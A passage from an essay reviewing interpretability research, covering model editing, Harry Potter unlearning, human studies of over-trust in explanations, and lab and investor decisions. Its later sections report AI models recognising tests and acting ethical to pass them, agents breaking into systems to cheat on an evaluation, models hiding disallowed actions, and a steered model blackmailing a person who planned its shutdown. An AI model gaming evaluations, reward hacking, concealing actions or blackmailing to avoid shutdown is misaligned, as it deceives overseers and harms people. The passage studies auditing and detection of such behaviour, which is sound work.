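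Editing many facts has become more feasible. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the sceptical paper, reports that two leading methods broke down after 2,000 edits in a row, while applying 10,000 edits together still worked. It also derives a way to make edits one at a time that gives the same weights as making them all at once, apart from rounding errors. But ROME itself lost almost all its effectiveness on CounterFact over long runs of edits to two Llama models in *ALOE* (2026).

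ROME has held up better as a research tool, which is how its inventors described it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) calls locating a fact and then editing it one of the mainstream approaches in the field. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that facts depend on the same kind of location in models that generate text by a different process, though edits with longer answers often failed in those models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reuses the edit that relocates the Eiffel Tower to Rome, to see which features in an attribution graph appear and disappear after the edit. Features for Roman history and mythology were among those that appeared.

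### Forgetting Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich at Microsoft tried to remove a model's knowledge instead of changing it. They retrained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to respond as if it had not been trained on the Harry Potter books. When asked to name Harry's two best friends, the original model answered Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the retrained model answered "a talking cat and a dragon".

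The researchers needed to work out what a model that had never read the books would say. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it more likely to continue any sentence with details from them. Comparing its scores for each possible next token with the original's gives

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{trained}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

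If the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "her" at 8, and the extra training raises "Ron" to 11, then with $\alpha = 5$, the value the researchers used, "Ron" drops to 5 and "her" becomes the preferred word. The researchers also replaced about 1,500 distinctive terms with ordinary ones, such as "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", and used the original model's predictions on the altered text. They then trained the model to give these generic continuations when it read the real books.

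The method took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 to train the original model. The abstract says it can "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". This suggested that a company facing a copyright claim might have a cheap alternative to training a new model.

The opening figure shows nine prompts on which the model appears to have forgotten the books, but the paper also reports a test on 300 prompts. GPT-4 wrote these from random passages of the books, and the researchers checked the final answers by hand. The model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and its results on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The paper includes two prompts on which the model still revealed knowledge of the books, and Eldan and Russinovich warn that their tests might miss knowledge that a determined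 questioner could draw out. They released the model and invited others to try.

Other papers found that models still knew about Harry Potter after unlearning. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concluded that removing Harry Potter is harder than reported. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that a model could retain facts about the characters even when unlearning looked successful. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) used 250 of the original prompts to test this unlearning method and three others on several models, with a model never trained on the books for comparison.

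That last study counts an answer as a leak if it contains even one correct reference. This standard is strict, because a model that names a character may still be unable to reproduce a chapter, and that difference could matter a great deal for copyright. But people also hope to use unlearning to remove dangerous technical knowledge, and a small remnant of that might be enough to cause harm.

The altered model also had faults that general benchmarks would not catch. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the model's answers denied J.K. Rowling's authorship of the series and credited one of the books to another writer. A model that doesn't know an answer might be expected to guess, but a company is unlikely to want its chatbot to make false statements about a real author.

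A simple baseline came only after the demonstration, when *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tried prompting and filtering instead of retraining. Some attempts succeeded and others failed. In one success, an ordinary Llama 2 chatbot said it had never heard of a magical device for time travel, even though it called the user Hermione. Its weights still held everything it had learned about the Harry Potter books. An answer that sounds ignorant therefore can't show whether knowledge is gone or just not expressed, and the striking completions in the original paper were answers of this kind.

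### What each team could show at the time

All three papers offered more than a striking example, but they had tested different things.

| Demonstration | Compared with | Range of cases | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | Training on the true reward, and one hand-written reward | Eight robotics tasks and seven games | Some failures described |
| Eiffel Tower | Fine-tuning and other editing methods | Thousands of false statements | Similar subjects and fluency, after one edit |
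| Harry Potter | Parts of the same method used alone | One series of books, 300 prompts | Seven general benchmarks |

Three chosen cases are not enough to estimate a success rate. All three are famous, and the backflip demonstration is famous partly because RLHF succeeded, so they don't show how often an obscure demonstration leads to a useful method.

These cases also don't show that thorough early testing predicts success. The ROME paper tested for side effects most directly, yet its method had problems when people made many edits or asked the model about an edit's consequences. Its tests were sound for single edits, which is all the paper claimed to offer. The Harry Potter paper claimed more than its tests could support, because ordinary prompts cannot establish that knowledge has been erased.

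The backflip paper's wide range of tasks was good evidence that learning from comparisons works in simulations and games, but it could not show that the method would work for language. OpenAI had to collect tens of thousands of new judgements to find out whether it would, and in the process discovered the copying and the preference for length.

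## How examples change viewers' confidence: experiments with people

Leavitt and Morcos warned that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not they do. Researchers can test this by asking people, with and without the picture, to predict what a network will do and to rate how sure they are. If the picture raises people's confidence but doesn't improve their predictions, those who rely on it will trust the method too much.

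### Predicting what activates a unit

A *feature visualisation* is an image that an algorithm generates to activate one unit of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible. A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. Olah and colleagues used these images heavily in their work on the network InceptionV1. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn about that network from the images.

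Participants saw nine synthetic images that strongly activated a unit and nine that had the opposite effect. They then chose which of two photographs would activate the unit more. As a baseline, they did the same task with ordinary photographs as the examples.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no examples. Since guessing gives 50%, people would score 82% by knowing the answer 64% of the time and guessing otherwise, and 92% by knowing it 84% of the time. The synthetic images were therefore informative, but photographs were better and need no special algorithm. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with scores of 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.

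Confidence rose along with accuracy. When participants answered correctly, they were highly certain much more often with photographs than with synthetic images, and they answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. The experiment therefore gives no sign that synthetic images created false confidence. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to understand.

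Borowski and colleagues also compared units hand-picked as easy to interpret with randomly chosen ones. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant. Ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result is some evidence that the choice of units in published galleries matters less than critics feared.

Supporters of synthetic images also argued that these images isolate what a unit responds to, whereas a photograph of a dog contains both an eye and a face and can't show which of the two the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowd workers. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part.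 One square reduced the unit's activity as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Anyone who knew what the unit responded to should have been able to tell which copy still activated it more.

Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, including photographs, and 60% with none. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object covered would have scored 63% without any examples. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers. Synthetic images therefore showed no clear advantage at the task they were supposed to help with most, although the squares had a fixed size and couldn't cover every cause precisely, which limits what the test could detect.

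*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original task with more than 1,900 people and nine networks, and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest. Some researchers had hoped that larger networks would be easier to understand, since they have room to give each concept its own unit. The largest network tested had 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1, and some had trained on 400 times as many images. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on all nine.

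That figure came from an easy test, in which one photograph was among those that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same examples but also tested people on slightly less extreme photographs, such as one that activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Some units that had been easy to predict became hard, so success on the easy test did not show which units people understood more generally. People seem to learn from top examples mainly how to recognize other top examples. Similarly, the label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature fitted strong activations much better than weak ones.

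### Saliency maps and a model called Vicki

Predicting a single unit is a specialised task, and most people would rather know what the whole system will do and when it will be wrong. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) studied how people predict the behaviour of a whole model, using one nicknamed Vicki that answers questions about pictures. Some participants predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

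In a preliminary study, people overestimated Vicki's accuracy, expecting it to be right about 75% of the time when it was right about 62% of the time. After 50 examples with immediate feedback, participants predicted Vicki's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for people who got no feedback. The researchers then added explanations to the feedback, showing some participants how confident Vicki was in its top five answers and others one of two kinds of heat map. None of these explanations significantly improved predictions. While trying out the tasks themselves, the researchers found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that might not exist.

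In another part of the study, which is closer to a feature gallery, some participants trained on montages of 4 to 16 pictures to which Vicki had given the same answer, while others trained on single pictures. The common pattern in a montage was easy to spot, and the montage group guessed Vicki's answer 69% of the time during training, compared with 49% for the other group. But when both groups were tested on new single pictures, the montage group scored 42% and the other group 51%. With only 14 people in each group, this result needs repeating, but it suggests that displays that group examples by the response they produce may teach viewers less than their performance during training implies.

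Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from saliency maps. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants studied 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Accuracy was 60.7% with the maps and 55.1% without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

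Even 60.7% is poor. The network identified the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, sometimes wrongly, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know the proportions in advance, but the comparison shows how little studying the examples had helped them. They did worst on the network's mistakes, where a warning would be most useful.

The maps helped people predict the network only a little, but they had a much larger effect on how people explained it. Participants listed what they thought the network was sensitive to. Things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the list for people who saw maps and 55% for those who didn't. The rest were general properties such as colour and lighting. The maps didn't make people more confident, and most participants were only slightly confident in their answers. A saliency map could therefore pass the randomisation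 tests described earlier and still do little to help people predict how a network will handle new pictures.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Clearer evidence of over-trust comes from people who use explanations at work. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists using two popular tools. One fits a model simple enough for people to plot the effect of each input separately. The other, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a more complicated model's prediction. Both produce charts of which inputs mattered most.

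The researchers gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's income and built six common problems into the data and the questions. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four participants showed any suspicion of this. Another noticed the spike but accepted it, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools partly because so many other people used them.

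A survey of 197 data scientists included something like a null control for viewers. About half saw the real charts of how important each input was to a model. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The two groups rated the explanations similarly reasonable and were about equally willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants thought it was ready to deploy.

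The scrambled charts did lower people's confidence that the model itself was reasonable. People who felt they understood the charts tended to read values off them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts represented.

Kaur and colleagues found that people who had more machine learning experience or read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. The charts also helped some participants find real faults. The study is good evidence that professionals can accept an explanation without checking it, but it doesn't show that such tools are useless.

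### Feeling informed and being informed

Later research often measures whether an explanation makes people feel better informed, which is easier than measuring whether they actually are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that most earlier work on incorrect explanations examined either trust or how accurate a person and an AI were together. If a wrong explanation makes the pair less accurate, the person may have misunderstood the model, or understood it well enough but relied on it too much.

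In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heat maps from seven decision scenarios, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. The experiment did not test whether people's understanding had improved. The higher ratings may reflect a real benefit, since the charts are hard to read, but fluent text could also raise ratings without teaching people much.

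Some explanations do improve understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Participants given a range of values understood the model significantly better than a control group given no explanation, and their behaviour showed more trust in it. Explanations that gave a single value did not produce both improvements. Explanations of the same kind can therefore have different effects, and a developer would have to test them to find out which ones work.

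Explanations can also raise people's trust when they shouldn't. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that explanations based on rules or examples often led people to rely more on an AI's predictions, including incorrect ones. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews cases in which people took an explanation of one decision as an account of the whole model. It connects this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how deeply they understand how something works. A reader would make a similar mistake by taking an attribution graph for one prompt as a description of how the model generally reasons.

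### Irrelevant neuroscience and pictures of brains

Psychologists had studied a related problem before most of this work began. In 2008 Weisberg and four co-authors asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. A bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that didn't help explain the finding.

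*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. All groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to the 48 experts, who liked good explanations less when it was added. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review, follow-up work found that neither the extra length nor the jargon accounted for the effect.

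The finding has held up reasonably well. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants found a mild effect on laypeople. In an online study of 430 people by Väth and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. It did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones.

Their classroom results differed. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the example about knowing a fact, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's. A single example can evidently give a misleading impression of the general effect.

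The evidence that brain images persuade people is weaker. *The power of blobs on the brain* (Jarrett, 2008) describes an experiment in which McCabe and Castel gave students 300-word news stories about invented studies with flawed reasoning. Students rated the reasoning more highly when the story came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. This finding became a popular explanation for the appeal of brain scans. Michael, Newman and colleagues later ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). After combining their data with the original results, they concluded that a brain image had little or no influence.

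BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that the pictures may have added little because the stories already contained persuasive neuroscience. An article from the radio station KNKX (2013) points to other experiments in which brain images did have an effect, and suggests that the images may persuade people who have no better way to judge the research. That could describe many people who see a steered chatbot or a circuit diagram, but the suggestion was tentative even for brain images.

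These results are evidence against a simple version of the worry about vivid demonstrations, that the picture itself is what persuades viewers. The viewer's existing opinions may matter more. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers judged the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it didn't. If people react to interpretability research the same way, a striking demonstration would mostly encourage those who already expected the method to work.

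### From these participants to alignment researchers

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers, students or data scientists. None of the studies recruited alignment researchers or funders as a group, and none measured how Golden Gate Claude affected anyone's beliefs. A gap between people's confidence and their accuracy on income charts can't show that Golden Gate Claude's users became overconfident, or by how much.

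The neuroscience experts and the more experienced data scientists were harder to impress, but expertise may not make people better at prediction. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between laypeople and participants familiar with image networks in predicting what activates a unit. An alignment researcher may therefore be more sceptical of a feature gallery than a member of the public, but not much better at using it to predict how the model will behave.

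The bridge chatbot also differed from everything these participants saw. Its users could type their own questions and get immediate feedback, as the people who learned to predict Vicki did. They may have learned a good deal about that one chatbot. Researchers could test whether such experience also leads people to expect other features to steer just as well. They could randomly assign people to chat with a steered model, read a description of it or see a random sample of steering results, and then ask them to estimate how often steering succeeds on concepts that weren't hand-picked. Benchmarks such as *AxBench* now provide measured rates to compare with those estimates.

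## What laboratories and funders did afterwards

In April 2025, eleven months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay urging companies, academics and governments to do more for interpretability. The essay describes Golden Gate Claude as the most memorable use of features. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups in the field. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

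In his essay, Amodei uses the bridge demo to explain what steering is, but he argues for more investment, including by Anthropic, on other grounds. He credits his optimism mainly to the circuit-tracing results and to an exercise in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw. He also concedes that there was still a gap between theory and practical value.

The circuit results were themselves chosen examples, and Amodei's account of them omits some caveats. He describes a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin without mentioning the direct connections from Dallas to Austin, or that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. He also writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had close to that many entries, but about two-thirds of them were dead. Anthropic's research notes from July 2024 put the number of features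 found at 13 million.

### Goodfire's investors

In the same month, the interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic as another investor. The company was less than a year old and had raised its first $7 million six months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

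All of this money came after the bridge demo, but the timing doesn't show that the demo caused the funding. The best evidence for a connection is in Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, where the firm praises Goodfire for making "brain surgery" on neural networks possible, a phrase that would also describe Golden Gate Claude well. But Menlo Ventures could have learned about steering from research papers or from Goodfire itself. It also runs the fund through which it first backed Goodfire jointly with Anthropic, so it had a more direct source than a public chatbot. Investors also write such posts partly to promote a company they now partly own.

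Menlo Ventures adds that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic employed the researchers who had made the demo, so it presumably based its view of the technology on their work rather than on the chatbot's popularity.

Goodfire explains its later funding round in more general terms. The company says it was founded because the most advanced AI models are black boxes that behave unpredictably. Someone could believe that and invest in a company trying to fix the problem without having seen a steered answer.

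The field also began growing before the demo, so the demo cannot explain all of its growth. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes "enormous hype" around the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. He says the number of researchers grew from a handful to hundreds in five years. Nanda's team had been working on sparse autoencoders for months when Golden Gate Claude appeared.

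### Why Google DeepMind stepped back

In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Smith and colleagues announced that Nanda's team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that their failed attempt to detect harmful requests with SAE features was disheartening, but would not have been enough by itself to change their priorities. Other teams had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, unlearning and steering, and most of the successes with a clear baseline came from niche or contrived settings.

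They didn't consider any one of these failures strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But if SAEs were a great advance, they argued, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives. Suppose a transformative tool would lose 40% of fair comparisons and a modestly useful one would lose 80%. Someone who starts at even odds should put the chance that the tool is transformative at 33% after one loss and about 6% after four. The real drop should be smaller, because some researchers worked on more than one of the studies.

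Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They reasoned that so much investment made sense mainly if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They said they were not claiming that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them. They expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating mysterious behaviour, and admitted that they could not easily tell a permanent flaw from one that a better design would fix. Their guess is about how many people should work on SAEs, so it could be right even if SAEs are useful.

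In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team explained what it thought had gone wrong: its researchers had spent much of 2024 trying to get better reconstruction from fewer active features, without knowing what a better score would allow anyone to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year, and that he began to learn more once the team asked what it could do with SAEs.

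By this account, the team lost time because it trusted a number, not because a gallery misled it. Olah and Jermyn had warned about trusting numbers in this way. But Google DeepMind drew a different lesson from theirs and now wants better measurements from tasks that matter for safety.

Some readers thought this lesson would do harm. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that nobody can foresee the practical value of the most important breakthroughs, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers judged against simple baselines will keep whatever beats the baseline and drop work that produces understanding.

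Google DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. This is a good reply to the claim that measurement crowds out understanding. The team still plans to run curiosity-driven projects, but aims to give them about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the insight. Two weeks seems short for the sort of discovery the commenter had in mind, though the team acknowledges that the ideal time will vary.

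### What Goodfire stopped offering

Goodfire had built a product on the ability shown in the bridge demo. In November 2024, its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that developers who write prompts are trying to activate features indirectly, and could do better by changing them directly. For example, a company with ten kinds of customer could keep one prompt and adjust features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts.

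To support this, Goodfire showed a chart of how average answer length changed with steering strength, and a screenshot of "Conscious Llama", a steered model that discussed questions about consciousness that the original would not. The chart is a real measurement, but the post includes no comparison with asking the model for answers of different lengths. Two months later, *AxBench* found that prompting was far better than SAE features at steering towards most concepts.

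In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to the post announcing that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API (which let other programs use the service). It didn't explain why in the notice. The company may have decided that feature steering didn't work well enough, but it could also have retired the service because few people used it, it cost too much to run, or the company had a newer product to sell.

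Goodfire's later work includes much more detection. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. The post opens with an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to learn how to cheat on an evaluation. Earlier measured comparisons had supported a move toward detection, since simple probes did very well at it while SAE features did poorly at steering. The timing alone can't show that Goodfire made the move because of those results.

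In November 2026, after Goodfire had retired its SAE service, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had helped discover the curve detectors while at OpenAI and had since joined Goodfire.

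### Anthropic's new priorities

Two months after the bridge demo, Olah wrote in Anthropic's July 2024 notes that there was a lot of cause for optimism about understanding neural networks mechanistically. He listed five remaining hurdles and thought researchers could work on them in parallel.

Olah was one of the approach's strongest advocates, and he wrote these notes soon after its most famous success. In them he also described a problem that could make a complete account impossible. The team had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about individual coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that there were at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found. Some features might be too rare for researchers ever to find, and he compared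 these to dark matter.

By December 2026 the team had changed its focus. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

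Another reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people learn less by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" when they did so.

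The update is therefore weaker evidence against the early demonstrations than it may seem. A team could postpone the goal of complete understanding because the company needs monitors now, and still believe the goal is achievable. Anthropic also did not give up on SAEs. A contribution to its June 2026 notes calls them a valuable tool and describes a new variant.

The update does bear on Amodei's goal for 2027. Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Less than a month before 2027, interpretability was helping to detect problems but could not yet be relied on to detect most of them.

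### Steering in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before its release in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a surprising 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team responded by steering the model away from the idea that it was being tested.

The method was close to the simplest form of steering. Nanda describes taking two prompts, one telling the model that it is in a test and the other that it is talking to a real user, and subtracting the difference between their activations. This raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%. An auditor who relied on the original score would have thought the model safer than it was.

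The 8% figure should be interpreted with some care, because steering can damage a model in other ways, and a damaged model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to testing. Google DeepMind describes ruling this out as a core difficulty. One way to check is to steer with unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

Google DeepMind reported that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best in a comparison that included SAE features. Features had usually beaten such vectors in Templeton and colleagues' small comparison, but only on concepts for which a feature was already known to work.

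Golden Gate Claude made steering famous and may have encouraged people to try it in audits. But the kind of steering that worked in audits is older than the demo, and a similar method had already beaten SAE features in *AxBench*. *AxBench* was therefore a better guide than the demo to what would help.

### Activations translated into text

The tools behind Anthropic's newer monitors have a different history. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

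As with SAE features, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the first copy can invent thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Both problems matter in a monitor because a fluent false description could mislead an investigator more than an obscure feature would.

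Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers present these cases as case studies and check them with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

The public therefore learned of this method through both examples and measurements. The paper describing the audit also reports that descriptions became more informative during training in three models, and it includes the comparison described earlier, on a model with a hidden motivation. Kantamneni had previously helped lead the study of 113 datasets in which SAE probes brought no overall benefit, so at least one of the inventors already knew that a promising method can fail to beat a baseline.

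Anthropic describes the work less cautiously on its web page about the team. It says it has learned to understand models' inner workings "in plain language", and summarises the research as translating Claude's thoughts into text. Someone who read only this page would probably expect the tools to be more reliable than Lindsey thinks they are.

### Features and probes in auditing work

Amodei had been encouraged by a search for a planted flaw, which was practice for real audits. One group at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing the objective. The teams received the model and a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, they were told one of 52 behaviours the model had learned and had to explain its cause.

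Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some made productive use of interpretability tools. The exercise had a right answer that the teams did not know, but it does not show how often they would have succeeded without the tools.

SAE features and their relatives became known mainly through galleries. Anthropic has used them in auditing, and has also found that galleries can mislead auditors. Its May 2026 notes describe two features that respond to the word "green" in similar texts. When researchers asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing the second did not. The second feature concerned the numerical codes that programmers use for colours.

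The researchers assembled ten groups of lookalike features, each containing one feature that changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing averages 0.5. When it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, it scored 0.457, little better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately difficult, so top texts are probably more useful for ordinary features.

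The same problem came up in a test for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. It normally recognised the test and refused to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation, with similar top texts. Steering with one of them made the model blackmail the person, while steering with the others had no effect. An auditor who chose a feature to monitor by reading its top texts could easily have picked one that had no effect.

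The case for probes has never depended much on collections of vivid examples, because researchers can measure a probe's accuracy on new data. Goodfire presents its reward-hacking probes as efficient enough to run in real time and at scale.

Individual neurons may also be more useful than they once seemed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in open models as detectors and steering vectors, without any training. Selected neurons were generally better than keyword search at finding harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. Templeton and colleagues had found random neurons much harder to interpret than random features, but an auditor can search for the neurons that suit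 a task. The research provides another low-compute baseline for judging SAEs, though it was not part of a release audit.
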